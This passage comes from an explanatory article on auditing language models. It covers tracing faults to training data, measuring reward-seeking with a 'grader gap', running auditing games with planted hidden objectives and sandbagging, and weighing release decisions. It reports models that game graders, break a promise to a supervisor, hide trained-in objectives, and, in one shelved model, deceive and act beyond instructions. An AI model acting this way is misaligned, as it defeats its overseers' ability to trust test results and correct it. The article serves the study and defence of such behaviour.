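These figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet the faults, because the search looks for the worst prompts it can find. Tülu 3's scores may also be high partly because the list of features came from its own training data. The faults were repeatable, though. The team reworded the top 45 prompts from each search 20 times and sampled 100 responses to each version. The fault generally recurred in tens of percent of responses, except in the search for needless mathematics, which found few faults. A lab could estimate how many users are affected by looking for the same features in its own logs.

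SURF still needs someone to describe the fault, though the description can be as broad as "a reply that a reasonable user would find baffling". It also tests only single replies. For longer conversations, labs can use an auditing agent such as Petri, a language model that runs the target model through many scenarios and scores the transcripts.

### From an odd behaviour to its source

A companion tool, TURF, looks for the training examples behind a fault. A language model first lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a bad response, TURF identifies the feature most responsible for the fault and finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data. It then counts how often each feature of the prompt that led to the bad response accompanies them, and the most frequent one is the suspected trigger.

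Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code nobody had asked for when a question used formal language. TURF found elaborate vocabulary in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 closest matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. Auditors need to compare a count like 831 with how common the feature is overall, since a feature found in most prompts would score highly for any behaviour.

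Very few training examples can be enough to change a model's behavior. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training prompts taught the model that Ai2 had made it, but it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

The case most relevant to flattery involves data meant to prevent it. Tülu 3's training included about 11,000 examples of pushing back against users. In around 250 of these, the user asked a question with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the response corrected it. The model also learned to reject true premises, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

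Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model. It denied real inventions less often when they removed the false-premise examples or added correctly answered questions about real inventions. In every version, it still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. Removing the rest of the push-back data also reduced the denials, so the 250 false-premise examples weren't solely responsible. A lab that trains against sycophancy should therefore include plenty of examples in which the user is right.

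The team traced faults only to SFT data, although it tested the model after DPO and RL. One habit, inventing the output of a math tool the model didn't have, persisted through RL on math problems. To trace a fault that comes from a reward, the auditor would still need to compare rewards, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, where the grader may be a reward model, a test's scoring system or a monitor. In one example, a model had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. A reward-seeking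 model may behave honestly in a test only because it infers that the test rewards honesty.

The researchers fine-tune the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbooks, that present a claim about the grader as fact. Describing the grader in the prompt is unreliable because the model may not trust the description. Reading the model's written reasoning is also unreliable because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

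Instilling one belief about what the grader rewards isn't enough to show that a model seeks reward. If the documents say the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in Python, and the model starts writing more of them, it may be seeking reward. But it may also have inferred that users like list comprehensions, or the documents may have made them more prominent. To separate these explanations, the researchers train two copies of the model. One learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, and the other learns the reverse.

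grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when leadership favours them

If the rates are 70% and 20%, the gap is 50 points and the model is following the grader. A model that followed leadership would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so the effect of a style's prominence should largely cancel out.

The team applied this to checkpoints from an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, whether the opposing preference came from users, leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The gaps stayed small when those three conflicted with one another in the documents, so RL had mainly increased the model's sensitivity to the grader.

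The honesty tests showed the same pattern. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies of the early checkpoint kept the promise about equally often, but the copies of the late checkpoint differed greatly. A test about falsifying regulatory reports gave a similar result.

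The team tested the measure on models with known tendencies. The grader gap was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 for the original. The team also trained three versions to be sycophantic, one each towards the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please. Because even the original model had a gap of 33 points, an auditor should compare each checkpoint with an earlier one and not expect a gap of zero.

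These results come mostly from coding style and from checkpoints without safety training, so they provide little evidence of how much released models seek reward. They still weaken the case for trusting a good test score. The method would need careful adaptation for user feedback, because the user is effectively the grader. A lab could write one set of documents in which users give a thumbs-up to agreement but say they want candour, and another in which they give a thumbs-up to candour but say they want agreement.

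### Planting faults to test the audit

One team can test an audit by planting a fault in a model and asking another team to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. They then trained it to hide this objective. Some auditing teams found the objective, but Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that others failed after tens of hours of work. In a separate game, auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one correctly.

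Kocher and colleagues' own method gives auditors a cheap head start. It compares the trained model with the model it started from, using ordinary text unrelated to the fault:

change for a token = trained model's logit − starting model's logit

A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

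On an open copy of the Marks model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, the top tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. They included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "atomic". On Spanish and multilingual texts, they included colour words, which matched a bias about colour words in Spanish answers.

A token like "chocolate" can point an auditor to a topic, but it doesn't show that the model adds chocolate to unsuitable recipes. The researchers also had the full list of 52 biases when they matched tokens to biases, so words as general as "math" and "Tech" could match one by luck. In a fairer test, they gave the tokens to an auditing agent that didn't know the answer. On models trained on narrow topics, the agent did better with these tokens than with those from a rival method, even when two thirds of the training data was unrelated.

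In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) try to make a hidden preference easier to see. They gave a small Llama model a liking for owls or Fanta that appeared only when somebody raised the subject. They then froze the original model, attached a small set of trainable parameters equivalent to a 16-token prefix, and trained this prefix to imitate the biased model's probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The prefix was too small to copy everything, so it mostly copied the strongest consistent difference between the two models, which was the hidden preference. It left out much of the behaviour that had kept the preference hidden.

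The researchers had Petri audit each model 30 times, with instructions adapted to look for preferences.

| Hidden preference | Model | Audits that found it before | Audits that found it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Llama | 37% | 70% |
| Fanta | Llama | 33% | 100% |
| Owls | Qwen | 12% | 40% |
| Fanta | Qwen | 8% | 47% |

Larger add-ons learned the preference too, but they also copied the concealment, and detection stayed below 50% on Llama. In a separate experiment, 28 of 30 audits using the small prefix still found the liking for owls after further RL on mathematics.

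Both methods need the starting model and the suspect model's logits, so a lab can use them to audit its own feedback training, but an outside auditor with only chat access can't. Both tests also involved distinctive subjects. Feedback that made a model slightly more flattering might raise only the logits of common words such as "great", which would be much harder to interpret than "Kotlin".

### Some planted faults are too easy to find

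Talaei and colleagues planted preferences in the model by training it to behave as though it had a hidden system prompt. The prefix that recovers a preference acts on the model much like a prompt, which they think is part of why it works. They expect weaker results for faults introduced in other ways, such as through poisoned data.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, show how much the training method can matter. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk with seven methods, adjusting the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with four techniques that examine a model's internal activations.

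Success varied widely between versions that behaved almost identically. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, did among their worst on the most realistic versions. The team had made these by altering part of the preference data in the model's original DPO stage instead of adding a separate round of training afterwards. The oracles identified the quirk in these versions about 11% of the time, compared with 41% across all the directly trained models. They succeeded 16% of the time on models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 6% of the time when that other model had learned it through DPO.

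Those hard cases resemble production most closely. User feedback enters through preference training alongside a lot of ordinary data, and ChatGPT's goblins reached later models through answers written by earlier ones. Diluting the data is not enough to make a test realistic. When the team mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four.

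The models had only about a billion parameters, the quirks were benign, and the team did not test Diff Mining or Distill to Detect. Even so, the results give good reason to distrust a detection rate measured on faults that were all planted the same way.

A lab could run a harder auditing game on its own pipeline. One team would alter a small share of real user ratings to favour falsely reassuring responses, then run the usual reward modelling and RL. The auditors would receive the resulting model and several trained on unaltered ratings, to test whether their method also raises false alarms. The lab should repeat the game with different faults, strengths and stages. A handful of games would still give only a rough estimate of how often the auditors detect faults. If they find eight faults out of ten, their true detection rate for faults of that kind could be from about 44% to 97%.

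### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen responses and find no false reassurance. If its true rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

A service that produces a billion responses a day could therefore have a clean sample and still give false reassurance up to a million times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean responses.

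The calculation also assumes that the graders catch every case. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to 0.125%, or 1.25 million cases a day. No language-model judge catches every case, so a lab should measure its judge's miss rate on known examples before quoting a bound.

Sampling where the fault is most likely gives a much tighter bound on how often it occurs. If false reassurance occurs only in medical conversations, and these make up 1% of traffic, a general sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. The upper bound within medical conversations is then nearly 10%. Drawing all 3,000 responses from medical conversations lowers that bound to 0.1%, or at most 10,000 cases a day. The lab can use the earlier steps of the audit to choose which conversations to sample. A search like SURF is better at finding a fault, but because it selects prompts that elicit bad responses, the failures it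 finds can't be used to bound how common the fault is.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is sound if the lab tested several candidates and chose one that passed. A model with a fault in 0.05% of responses has a 22% chance of showing no faults in a sample of 3,000. If a lab tests five candidates with the same fault, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. The lab should therefore record the candidates that failed and test the model it selects on a fresh, larger sample.

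### When measures conflict

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped the launch because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed the decision. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

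Other measures favored releasing the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that it was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had let good A/B results outweigh its testers' doubts, but this time it gave more weight to the alignment tests. The deception could have come from many rewards, so the decision isn't evidence that user feedback caused it.

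Averaging the measures into one release score would invite the opposite result. Suppose capability counts for 50%, user approval for 30% and honesty for 20%. A candidate that gains 10 points on capability and 10 on approval but loses 20 on honesty comes out 4 points ahead. A minimum standard for honesty would stop it, however well it did elsewhere. Here are some sensible defaults, which a lab should adopt before it sees any results:

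| Conflict | Decision |
|---|---|
| Users prefer the model, but tests confirm that it deceives them | Block the release |
| Average results are good, but a small group comes to serious harm | Block the release until a fix works for that group |
| Experienced testers suspect a fault that no test measures | Hold the release until somebody has tested for it |
| One sample shows a serious fault and a second is clean | Combine the samples and collect more |
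| Honesty tests are clean, but the grader gap has grown sharply | Hold the release and test honesty in settings that don't look graded |

Minor faults don't need to block a release. A model that overuses "goblin" can be released with a note about the known problem, but a model that invents test results should not be released.

Some checks need to come before the release decision, because a lab's own staff and systems use new models first. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The company says it also held back some larger RL runs for future Astra models while it set higher safety and security standards for their training environment, and that it restarted one of the runs on 28 August.

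When a model is blocked for failing tests, the lab should fix the signal or data that caused the fault, retrain from a checkpoint that predates the fault, and judge the new model on tests that weren't used in the repair. If the model is seeking reward, training it on the tests it failed may only teach it what those tests reward.
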